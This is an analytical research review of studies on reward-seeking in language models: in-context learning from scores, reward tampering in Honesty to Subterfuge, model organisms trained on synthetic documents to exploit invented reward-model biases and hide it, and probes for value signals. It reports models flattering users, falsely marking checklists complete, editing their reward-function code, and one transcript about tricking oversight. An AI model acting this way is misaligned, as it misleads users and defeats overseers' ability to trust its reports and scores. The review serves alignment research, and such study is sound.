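Song and colleagues' experiments with fixed parameters suggest that large models can already use scores. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 graded its own steps and saw those grades in later prompts. Within 50 rounds, it solved 90 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 49 percent with independent sampling.

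A second test rules out the possibility that the model was only searching through what it already knew. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, asked it to write the abstracts, and scored each one by its word overlap with the real abstract. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44, while the model that saw its scores reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The model could learn about a text it had never read from the scores, much as a model can learn about the grader's convention from the 0 in the median example.

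Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*. They let Qwen-3.5-9B accumulate attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks under four conditions: true scores, reversed scores, random scores, and no scores. In all four, the model did clearly better than when sampling without any history, and the improvement curves were nearly the same. It did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones on the two programming benchmarks. The similarity of the curves is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was learning from its rewards.

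They then measured what the model did with each earlier attempt. Without any history, 16.3 percent of its programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. Showing it those attempts, with no scores, raised this to 34.3 percent. Scores had a much smaller effect:

- The model reproduced the best stored attempt 1.8 percent of the time with no scores, 3.0 percent with true scores, and 1.6 percent when a false score marked that attempt as the worst.
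- Moving the same attempt to the end of the prompt, with its true score, raised the figure to 13.2 percent.
- Marking every attempt as a failure lowered the overall rate of copying only from 30.5 to about 27 percent.

Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the score on an attempt's log-probability at no more than about 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt at all. That figure compares a scored attempt with an unscored one, but comparing a true score with a false one is more relevant to an experiment on visible scores. For the worst attempt, the difference between true and false scores is 0.114, or about 27 percent of the 0.416 effect of showing the attempt. This is still modest, but it is in the direction expected from reinforcement learning.

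Their most quotable result is that, across six models, true scores beat both random and reversed scores in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs. This result deserves less weight because in 213 of the other pairs, true scores brought no improvement over sampling without history, so there was no improvement for the scores to explain. The result also counts ties as insensitivity to reward. If the type of score made no difference and ties never occurred, true scores should have come first in at least a third of the remaining 147 pairs. They did so in fewer than a tenth, so ties were probably common.

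The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A model can often judge a short program for itself, so a score adds little, but it can't judge how closely an answer resembles an abstract it has never seen. The models also differ, and Kwon and colleagues leave open how models with more than 100 billion parameters behave. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) proves by construction that generating from pairs of answers and scores can resemble a policy-gradient update inside the network's activations. The construction shows what a network could compute, but Kwon and colleagues' results with reversed scores are evidence that the models they tested mostly compute something else.

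The weak response matters for training because reinforcement learning can strengthen it. A model that is already slightly more likely to drop an attempt after a low score will sometimes get more reward by doing so, and updates can then make the behavior more likely.

### Cheating after seeing the score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied what happens when the only way to score well is to cheat. They used slightly modified versions of five tasks from a 2024 Anthropic curriculum. The model scores well in the first task by agreeing with a user's philosophical opinions, in the second by overrating a user's bad poems, and in the third and fourth by reporting that an incomplete checklist is complete. The fifth task is to find a number that no file contains, in a folder that also holds the code for the model's reward function. The model scores well only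 by editing that code.

In the visible-score condition, the model attempts a task and then sees its reward. If the reward is below a threshold, the model is prompted to reflect on how to do better and tries again with everything so far in its context. The whole sequence is one rollout, which ends at the first success. In the comparison condition, the model gets one attempt and never sees a score.

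The first experiment involved no training. On the harder version of the checklist task, gpt-4o-mini cheated in about ten of 512 rollouts with reflection (2 percent) and in none of 10,240 single attempts. Other models cheated in up to 97 percent of rollouts with reflection. In single attempts, gpt-4o cheated 0.2 percent of the time and o1-mini 1.1 percent. No untrained model tampered with its reward function in either condition.

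A rollout gives gpt-4o-mini several chances to succeed, but the extra chances can't explain its result, so something in the context made cheating more likely. The longest rollouts that McKee-Reid and colleagues report have ten attempts, so 512 rollouts contain at most 5,120 attempts. Zero successes in 10,240 single tries suggests a true rate below about 0.03 percent, which would give at most one or two successes in 5,120 attempts.

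The experiment doesn't show that the score caused the cheating, because the retrying model also learns that it has failed, is told to reflect, and can read its earlier attempt. Kwon and colleagues found that replacing raw attempts with written reflections cut copying of old programs from 30.5 to about 12 percent, while changing the scores hardly affected it. Jiang and colleagues also found reflections more useful than raw attempts. The reflection may therefore have caused most of the cheating, and a prompt that said "that attempt was unsatisfactory, think again" might have produced much the same cheating without a score.

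### What the finetuned models learned

The second experiment did train models, using expert iteration, which samples attempts, keeps those that score above the threshold, and finetunes the model to imitate them. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained gpt-4o-mini on the first four tasks in order, each time using the latest finetuned model to generate the next set of examples. One arm collected examples from single attempts and the other from rollouts of up to five attempts with visible scores and reflection. Both arms had the same budget of generated tokens for each task. If a task yielded fewer than ten examples, the run stopped.

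Reward tampering appeared in two of the three runs that used reflection and in none of the three that used single attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues stress that it was very rare even in those two runs. The comparison also seems less even than these counts suggest, given the number of examples behind each run.

| Training task | Single attempts: runs 1, 2, 3 | Visible scores and reflection: runs 1, 2, 3 |
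|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating the poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist, easier version | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 (stopped) |
| False checklist, harder version | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

Only one of the three single-attempt runs finished the curriculum, compared with two of the three reflection runs. The other two single-attempt models never trained on a false checklist, so their failure to tamper is weak evidence about whether models trained on the same examples with hidden scores would tamper. The sample is also small. If two of six runs produce tampering and the method makes no difference, there is a one in five chance that both are reflection runs.

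The rates in the study's appendix show that generalization depended heavily on finding examples of cheating to finetune on. After finetuning on the poem task, models in the single-attempt arm cheated on the easier checklist in only 0.10 to 0.20 percent of 1,024 attempts. Two runs stopped there. The third collected 19 examples, and after finetuning on them, its rate of cheating on the harder checklist rose from 1.07 to 84.66 percent. This model generalized from a few examples of cheating even though it had trained without displayed scores. But it never tampered with its reward function in 1,024 attempts, even after finetuning on 342 more examples.

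How to interpret the reflection arm depends on what those examples contained. McKee-Reid and colleagues write that the episode that passed the threshold went into the training set. They use "episode" for a single attempt and "rollout" for the whole sequence, so the earlier attempts, their scores and the reflections were probably left out, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If so, the finetuned model learned to imitate the final, successful attempt without seeing the feedback that had led to it. This resembles Alex Turner's suggestion of removing an instruction to maximize reward before training on the examples generated with it.

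Visible scores would then have changed which behavior the program found and copied, without giving the model any practice at reading a score. The training text could incidentally keep some trace of the feedback if the model's reasoning in the final attempt mentions its earlier failure. Even if the scores stayed in the training text, the evaluation couldn't show that the model had learned to respond to them, because each finetuned model got a single attempt with no score displayed.

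The opening instructions in both arms, including the single-attempt arm, told the model that it was in reinforcement learning, that a preference model computed its reward, and that scores ran from roughly −5 to 15. Training in either arm could therefore have strengthened reasoning about the grader. In one tampering transcript, the finetuned model wrote in its reasoning that editing the function would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". This suggests reward-seeking, but one transcript can't establish a general motive. A reader commenting under *Sycophancy to subterfuge* examined the samples counted as tampering in the original Anthropic study and found that most weren't attempts to get more reward.

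The study is good evidence that feedback and reflection help a model discover ways of cheating that it misses in single attempts. It is also some evidence that the effects of training on those discoveries generalize. It doesn't show that a model learned to read a score and want it to be high.

### A controlled visible-score experiment

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains otherwise identical models with and without visible scores. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that successful reward hacking on serious-harm tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent after finetuning on examples with milder harms, with the scoring rule in the prompt. But it compares a model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much the visible rule contributed. The design below is this report's own proposal.

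Start with five copies of the same open-weight model and train each by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that leave something unstated, such as the median convention. Every task allows exactly three attempts, whether or not the earlier ones succeed, so another attempt reveals nothing about the last. After each attempt, the context gains one line, which differs between the arms:

- In the hidden arm, the line says that the score is unavailable.
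- In the true arm, it gives the grader's score from 0 to 10.
- In the shuffled arm, it gives the score of a random attempt at another task.
- In the irrelevant arm, it gives a random number from the same range and calls it a build number.
- In the reversed arm, it gives 10 minus the true score, with no explanation.

The training program updates the model on the grader's true score in every arm. If the true arm improves more between attempts than the shuffled arm, the model has learned to use the information in the score. A difference between the shuffled and irrelevant arms would mean that the word "score" affects behavior even when the number is useless, perhaps by reminding the model that something is grading it. The irrelevant arm also shows whether an extra number in the context has an effect by itself. The reversed arm carries the same information as the true arm but contradicts what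 the model has read about high scores, so it tests whether training can teach a new meaning for the number.

It is harder to give every arm the same data than the same number of training steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each model trains on its own attempts, and these soon differ between arms. A second version of the experiment should therefore use a fixed set of transcripts written by a model that sees no scores. A program makes five copies of the set and inserts the appropriate line after each attempt. Training then uses the same number of updates and the same advantages for each copy. Second attempts that happen to switch after a failure still earn more reward than those that repeat it, so a model can learn to use the score from these transcripts. If the true arm stands out only when models generate their own attempts, visible scores probably changed what the models tried, as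 they seem to have done in *Honesty to Subterfuge*.

The decisive comparison comes after training, on new tasks where the score and the user's request can conflict. Every model now sees the same prompts. The request explicitly gives the convention of averaging the two middle values. The experimenter writes the first attempt and displays a number that means failure, and the prompt states whether high or low numbers are good. In half the cases, the tests are sound and the first attempt is wrong. In the other half, the first attempt is right, but the prompt explains that a bug makes the tests require the lower middle value and that the user wants the correct function even if it fails. The table shows whether a model with each disposition would rewrite the function.

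| Disposition | Sound tests, 0 means failure | Sound tests, 10 means failure | Buggy tests, 0 means failure | Buggy tests, 10 means failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of rewriting after a low number | Rewrites | Keeps | Rewrites | Keeps |
| Using the score to do the task | Rewrites | Rewrites | Keeps | Keeps |
| Following the score itself | Rewrites | Rewrites | Rewrites | Rewrites |

The reversed arm could produce the opposite habit, rewriting after a high number. The experiment also needs matching cases in which the number means success, to catch a model that rewrites everything. A model might also rewrite a correct function because it misunderstood the note about the bug, so the experimenter should separately ask the model which function the user wants. If the model answers correctly and still writes the function that passes the buggy tests, it has shown the preference that marks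 a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The experimenter could also measure the outcome with a probe, for instance one built like the direction in *The Value Axis* (2026), which comes from conversations with visible feedback.

The hidden-score arm matters as much in these tests as the true-score arm. If models from both arms follow the score equally often, the tendency probably came from pretraining or reinforcement learning in general, rather than from seeing the score. Each arm needs several independent training runs, because thousands of test prompts can't make up for having trained only one model. With three runs per arm, if the arms didn't differ, there would still be a one in 20 chance that all three true-score runs would show the behavior and no hidden-score run would. With five runs per arm, the chance of such a complete split falls to one in 252.

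The experimenter must also decide how often the grader makes mistakes during training. With a perfect grader, training favors neither motive, and the experiment tests whether exposure to scores is enough to make the model favor one. If the grader is wrong on one task in ten, following the score earns more reward. A model in the true arm can then detect those mistakes when a correct answer gets a low score and learn to exploit them, while a model in the hidden arm has to guess where they are.

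## Teaching a model what its scorer prefers

A model that never sees its score can still exploit a grader's mistakes if it has read about them. Researchers can use synthetic document finetuning to teach a model about these mistakes, then reward it for exploiting some of them. If it also starts exploiting the ones it was never rewarded for, it has probably learned something more general than a set of habits.

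### Fifty-two invented preferences

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong, favoring Python variables in camelCase over the conventional snake_case, and giving lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Another language model then wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. The background text for the documents stresses that users don't share the reward models' preferences. On multiple-choice questions about the fiction, Haiku gave the correct answers an average probability of 42 percent before training on the documents and 90 percent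 afterwards.

Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. The held-out biases favor answers that:

- include a color word when the answer is in Spanish
- compliment the user when the answer is in Chinese
- follow a requested poem with extra rhymes about the task
- leave climate change out of discussions of the environment
- end discussions of law by urging the user to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime

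The first stage of this training was imitation. Marks and colleagues told the model to maximize its reward-model score and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. For example, when a user asked for a Python function that adds up certain numbers, the model wrote that reward models prefer camelCase and named a variable totalSum. The researchers deleted the instruction and the planning, discarded conversations in which a held-out bias could have applied, and finetuned the model on the 74,177 that remained. Turner suggests essentially the same recipe for producing a reward optimizer.

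The second stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A simulated reward model gave points for each trained bias that an answer exploited and heavily penalized any mention of reward-model errors. The penalty, which corresponded to one of the 47 trained biases, taught the model to hide that it was exploiting the biases.

The table shows how often the model applied a bias when it had the opportunity, with margins of two to four percentage points. The rates don't start at zero because ordinary Haiku sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe.

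| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

### Why the held-out biases matter

A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to tell someone with a question about contract law to call 911. Emergency calls have nothing in common with chocolate or camelCase, except that, according to the documents, reward models favor all three. If rewarding some of these behaviors brings out the others, training has probably strengthened a tendency to do whatever the model believes reward models favor.

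Marks and colleagues describe this using a distinction from philosophy. One employee wants to do whatever the boss likes, while another wants to do certain things that the boss happens to like. They behave identically until the boss's tastes change, and then only the first employee adjusts their behavior to match.

A control experiment supports this interpretation. The held-out rate was 20 percent when Marks and colleagues skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, and it was also 20 percent when they used the documents alone. Combining the two raised it to 45 percent, so the model needed both the knowledge and the reinforcement to reach the higher rate.

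Five behaviors are a small sample, but one odd behavior can't account for the result. If the average weights the five equally, a single behavior can raise it by at most 20 points, and the average rose by 28. Marks and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two other sets of held-out biases, testing twelve different behaviors in all, and found similar generalization.

A more serious worry is that a manual check found a few of the held-out behaviors in the imitation data. The control without documents doesn't fully remove this concern, because the documents might have made it easier for the model to learn from those few examples. Marks and colleagues therefore ran a version with no imitation stage, and exploitation of the held-out biases still rose.

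But that version can also reinforce behaviors it doesn't reward. If a Spanish answer earns points for quoting a country's population, the update reinforces any color word in the answer as well. Marks and colleagues did not filter out such answers. They argue that, because most of the documents discuss a single bias, the two behaviors would tend to occur together only if the model already connected both with pleasing reward models.

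A second test avoids the problem by using biases that appear nowhere in training. The model is given several news articles, one of which reports that reward models were recently found to favor, for example, code blocks or the word "riveting". It then answers a question about a different article. To check that the model hasn't simply become suggestible, other prompts attribute the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The original Haiku and the model trained only on the documents showed almost no special response to biases attributed to reward models. That response grew during the later training, and learning a fixed list of 52 behaviors can't explain the growth.

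### What the activations showed

Marks and colleagues define an objective by behavior, so the model could have one without representing it internally. To see whether the model represented its objective, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a million features on activations from the model's middle layer. One feature that was active on documents about reward-model biases was also active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding gold's atomic number to an answer about wedding rings.

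They also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active there more than 90 percent of the time. Two of these, active on 96 and 91 percent of the questions, concerned reward-model biases. The researchers looked there only after noticing one of the features, so they hadn't predicted this result.

To see whether the model used these features, Marks and colleagues steered with them. They found large effects on biased answers, but sometimes in the wrong direction, so that strengthening a feature made the biased text less likely. Anthropic's interpretability researchers later traced several related features through the same model and got clearer results by suppressing them:

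- After a one-line poem, the probability of starting the extra rhyme fell from about 48 to 12 percent.
- After a list of law schools, the model had gone on to mention 911 in 42 percent of samples and voting in 56 percent. These figures fell to 6 percent and zero.
- When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model switched from "chocolate" to "vegetables".

In the soup example, features for ordinary recipe content also promoted "chocolate" directly, and more strongly than the reward-model features did. The model had been trained to show the chocolate bias, but the extra rhyme and the 911 advice were held out, so it had been trained only on descriptions of them. In these three hand-picked cases, the model used its knowledge of reward models to produce the held-out behaviors, and had also learned a direct link from recipes to chocolate.

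Training on half a million documents about one subject may have made these features unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 model organisms, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. It compares each model's activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after finetuning. The difference often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For example, adding the difference to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts made the model answer a request for a joke with baking instructions.

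Haiku's reward-model features can't be only a residue of this kind. The main feature in the later analysis was active on all of 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without it. Later training had apparently tied the feature to the assistant's role. Even so, a model that came to seek reward without such documents might have a much weaker feature, or none that a sparse autoencoder could isolate. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data is a sensible precaution when building a model organism to test probes, because it removes most of the residue, though it sometimes makes the intended lesson harder to learn.

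### Acting out a description

The documents described language models as well as reward models. According to their shared background text, language models can learn to exploit reward-model errors, and they never mention reward models when asked to explain the resulting behavior. Haiku is a language model, so it was trained on a long account of how systems like itself behave. It may have learned to match that account without trying to please anything.

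Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, statements about the Assistant can shape its character, just as examples of its behavior can. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

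On this account, the finetuning examples indicated which character Haiku should play, and the documents described the rest of that character's behavior. A result from the original study fits this account well. Marks, Treutlein and their team put a marker before each document to keep the documents' style out of the model's ordinary output. Without the marker, the model showed the biases more often after training on the documents, before any training had rewarded it for doing so.

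The test with new biases counts against a narrow version of this reading, because code blocks and "riveting" weren't in the script. But the character could be "an AI that does whatever reward models like". A model playing that character would pass every test described so far and would also be reward-seeking in the behavioral sense. The readings would then differ mainly in where they say the tendency came from, which matters a great deal for whether ordinary training on scores could produce it.

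Training on documents that describe the same 52 biases but say language models ignore them could help separate these explanations. If rewarding 47 of the biases still made the model show the other five, it couldn't be copying the documents' account of language models. If the other five stayed at their starting rate, the original documents' account of language models probably caused much of the effect.

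### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with public weights. They used the same documents without the marker and held out five of 51 biases. They apparently moved the other bias from the original 52, against admitting that reward-model errors affect behavior, to a separate final stage that trained the model to conceal its objective.

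They also replaced imitation and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. They sampled six answers for each prompt, instructing the model to maximize the reward-model score in four of them. They then counted the biases that each answer exploited and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring.

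This training increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Imitating only the high-scoring answers also increased exploitation of the trained biases, but it reduced exploitation of the held-out biases to below the level seen after training on the documents alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter caused this. It was meant to remove every conversation in which a held-out bias could apply, but it may have caught answers that used a bias more reliably than answers that could have used one but didn't. The remaining examples would then teach an imitating model not to use the held-out biases. Preference training largely avoids this problem, because both answers in a pair usually leave out the same bias and only the difference between them affects training. The explanation is plausible, especially since imitation in the original study raised the held-out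 rate from 20 to 34 percent. So the result is weak evidence that imitation in general can't teach a broad aim.

The more important difference is in the test with new biases. Over Haiku's training, the gap between its response to reward models' tastes and its response to other people's grew by 11 percentage points. Llama's gap grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama generalized to biases that its documents had described, which a model following a script would also do, but it showed little sign of adopting new ones. The replication therefore supports the finding about held-out biases much better than it supports the claim that the model has a general aim.

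Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active both where Llama exploited several different biases and where the documents described those biases. The sparse autoencoder came from the original Llama and had never been trained on the documents, so fitting it to them didn't produce the feature. But in the original model the feature responded to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so it isn't a clean representation of reward. Steering would be needed to show whether the biased answers depend on the feature.

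### Documents that only discuss reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested how training on documents affects a model without any reinforcement for exploiting a grader. They continued training pretrained Anthropic models on one of two sets of documents. One set describes Claude as maximizing its reward above all else and always hacking when it can. The other describes Claude as putting the user's intent first and never hacking. Neither set demonstrates reward hacking, and both use the related vocabulary about equally often, so the presence of these words alone can't explain a difference between the resulting models.

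The models then worked on tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where hiding the phone's faults counted as hacking. A language model judged both the answers and the reasoning in the scratchpads.

| Measure and model | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
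| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about maximizing reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about maximizing reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The largest model hacked less after training on the second set of documents but reasoned about reward more. Some of those documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and a model with that belief can pursue reward by doing honest work.

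The effects varied across models. The hacking documents didn't increase hacking in a model that Hu and colleagues call L, and the opposing documents didn't reduce it in the smallest model, which struggled to stay on task. Some of the criteria for hacking were also vague, such as whether an answer used pretentious language.

These documents describe Claude by name, so the experiment tests almost directly whether a model acts out a description of itself. The results suggest that it does, to a modest degree. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in models they trained from scratch. Their finding bears on Turner's worry that models imitate stories about reward-hungry AI. After training on documents about AIs behaving well, models chose the misaligned one of two options 9 percent of the time, down from 45 percent. Documents about AIs behaving badly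 raised the rate only to 51 percent. On questions without matching documents, the good examples still helped, but the bad ones had no effect.

### What later training did

Hu and colleagues first gave Haiku reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The documents' effects were still visible afterward, even on a rare and serious form of cheating. Only the model that had read the hacking documents ever succeeded in overwriting the function that tested its Python code. It tried to do so in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model that had read neither set of documents.

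More realistic training removed most of these effects. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both reduced test overwriting to zero or within error of zero. The increase in deceptive behavior also disappeared, except in one version of the reinforcement learning. Slight increases in ordinary hacking remained after every method, though some were small enough to be noise. The reduction from the "never hacks" documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training.

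Tice and colleagues also found that later training weakened but did not erase the effects of documents about AI behavior. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned options 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one.

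Supervised training can suppress reward-seeking reasoning and still leave models that read the hacking documents readier to learn it again. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little of this reasoning after supervised training and trained them with reinforcement learning, using a grader that accepted both honest and hacked solutions. All of them hacked more, and those that had earlier read the hacking documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

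Training on documents is a less reliable way to control what a model learns from hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. They hoped this would prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave more widely, but it did not.

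### From a built motive to a natural one

The Haiku experiment shows that researchers can deliberately train a model to seek reward by teaching it about a scorer and reinforcing its use of that knowledge. When the model learned of a new reward-model preference, its answers to the same question shifted towards that preference. But Marks and colleagues had written this knowledge into half a million documents, told the model to maximize its score while it generated the examples, and then rewarded it specifically for exploiting errors. The experiment doesn't show whether reward-seeking arises without this preparation.

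In one control run by Marks and colleagues, a model that received the later training but not the documents also became more responsive to newly described reward-model preferences, though less so on average than the main model. They can't explain this, but suggest it may be connected with a general decline in the quality of the model's answers. The run still included imitation data from a model instructed to maximize its score, so it isn't a test of ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking in models that haven't been prepared this way by giving copies of the same model opposing documents about what its grader rewards.

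## Looking for a representation of expected score

Samuel Marks and his team knew what to look for inside Haiku because they had written the documents that taught it about reward models. In a model that hasn't been taught from such documents, researchers can look for a simpler quantity, the expected score of the answer it is writing.

Researchers collect answers with known rewards and record the model's activations (hidden states) at each layer. They train a probe to predict the reward from these activations and test it on new tasks. Finally, they remove whatever the probe relied on and see how the model's behavior changes. Probes do find a signal that predicts reward, even in models that never saw a score. It is much harder to show that the signal represents the score rather than something that usually accompanies a high score.

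### The value function

In reinforcement learning, the expected future reward from a given point is called the value function. For an answer in progress, it is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_T) \mid s_t\,\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the answer, $s_T$ is the finished answer, and $r$ is its reward. Suppose a model is halfway through the median function. If it finished the function 100 times from that point and 70 versions passed the tests, the value would be about 0.7. Suppose it then writes a line that returns the middle item without checking the length of the list, after which only 10 in 100 continuations would pass. The value falls to 0.1, and the change of −0.6 is called a temporal-difference (TD) error. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from such errors.

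Nobody tells a language model to compute this. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, suggest why it might do so anyway. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied choices, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of writing token $a$ next and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. If the only reward comes at the end, $Q^*(s,a)$ is just the value of the state that the token leads to. A token's log-probability then measures how much that token changes the value, so a good policy already carries information about TD errors. But it needn't carry the value itself. Adding 100 to every reward raises every value by 100 and leaves the policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation, not as a proof.

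There are also more practical reasons to expect a model to represent its expected score. A model that can detect when an attempt is going badly can start again, which often earns more reward. Predicting ordinary text may require something similar, since the next word in a worked solution is more likely to be "wait" if the solution has gone wrong.

### The sparse reward subsystem

Xu and colleagues looked for value signals in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They worked mostly on two Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

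Their probe is a two-layer network that takes the hidden state from one layer of the model and outputs a single number. They trained its last prediction to match the reward and each earlier prediction to match the next one. They tested it at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

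To find out how much of the hidden state the probe needed, they ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest. The AUC barely fell even when they discarded 99 percent, which leaves about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates in a layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", and found them using questions on mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. A few coordinates are therefore enough for the probe, but the others may also carry the information. If a model stored the signal redundantly, many different small subsets might work.

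The probe's predictions are also only modestly accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, its average AUC was 0.67. A linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest Qwen model it beat the probe on both benchmarks (0.77 against 0.71 on mathematics). The probe had an advantage, because its figures come from the best pruning level. Predictions were more accurate at the end of the answer, where the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8.

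The signal transfers to some extent. A probe trained on Llama's answers to the competition problems in MATH500 reached 0.69 on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 0.66 for question length. Both datasets consist of math problems, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

The most striking result came from ablation. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over four choices of layer, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent. In the worst case, it fell to 1.2 percent. Zeroing a random 1 percent left the average at 74.6 percent, and zeroing coordinates chosen by a probe for next-token prediction left it at 76.4. The damage in layer 2 was mostly limited to reasoning:

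| Benchmark | Task | Original accuracy | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These coordinates matter, but it isn't clear that they matter because they carry expected reward. A model that lost only its estimate of success should backtrack at the wrong moments or misjudge its answers, but it should still be able to do arithmetic. The 1.2 percent result looks more like general damage to the computation. Factual answers are also usually much shorter than worked solutions, so errors have less chance to build up. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the selected neurons might change if they trained the probe on different answers, and some overlap with coordinates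 that have unusually large activations. Zeroing coordinates chosen by several standard measures of unusual size or importance did less harm, but Xu and colleagues still regard the question as open.

They also looked for TD errors. At each paragraph break in an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times to estimate the value, then trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one break to the next. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the estimated changes, counting only changes larger than 0.3. They call the coordinates the probe relied on "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain, though they claim no biological correspondence.

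Even this weak signal could improve accuracy. A program had the model write four candidate continuations at each break and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random. This gain doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal, because the program chose the continuations.

Researchers had found similar signals before. In 2022, an Anthropic team added an output to a model and trained it to predict whether the model could answer a question. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) found features that correlated with TD errors while a model learned from its context in three simple tasks, including a grid world.

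### Before and after reinforcement learning

If training on scores built the signal, it should be weaker or absent before that training. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with two models trained from it with different reinforcement learning pipelines. When 1 percent of each layer's neurons are counted as value neurons, or about 36 per layer, the overlap they report implies that the original model shared about 16 of them with each trained model. Chance would give less than one. The two trained models shared slightly fewer with each other, about 14.

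So the signal seems to exist before reinforcement learning, in much the same place. But overlap can't show whether the signal became stronger, because the same coordinates could predict success better, worse or equally well after training. To measure strength, one would train the same kind of probe on each model and compare the AUCs. However, the trained model succeeds on different questions, so the value function that the probe predicts has also changed. A second comparison, in which both models read the same finished answers, would keep the target fixed.

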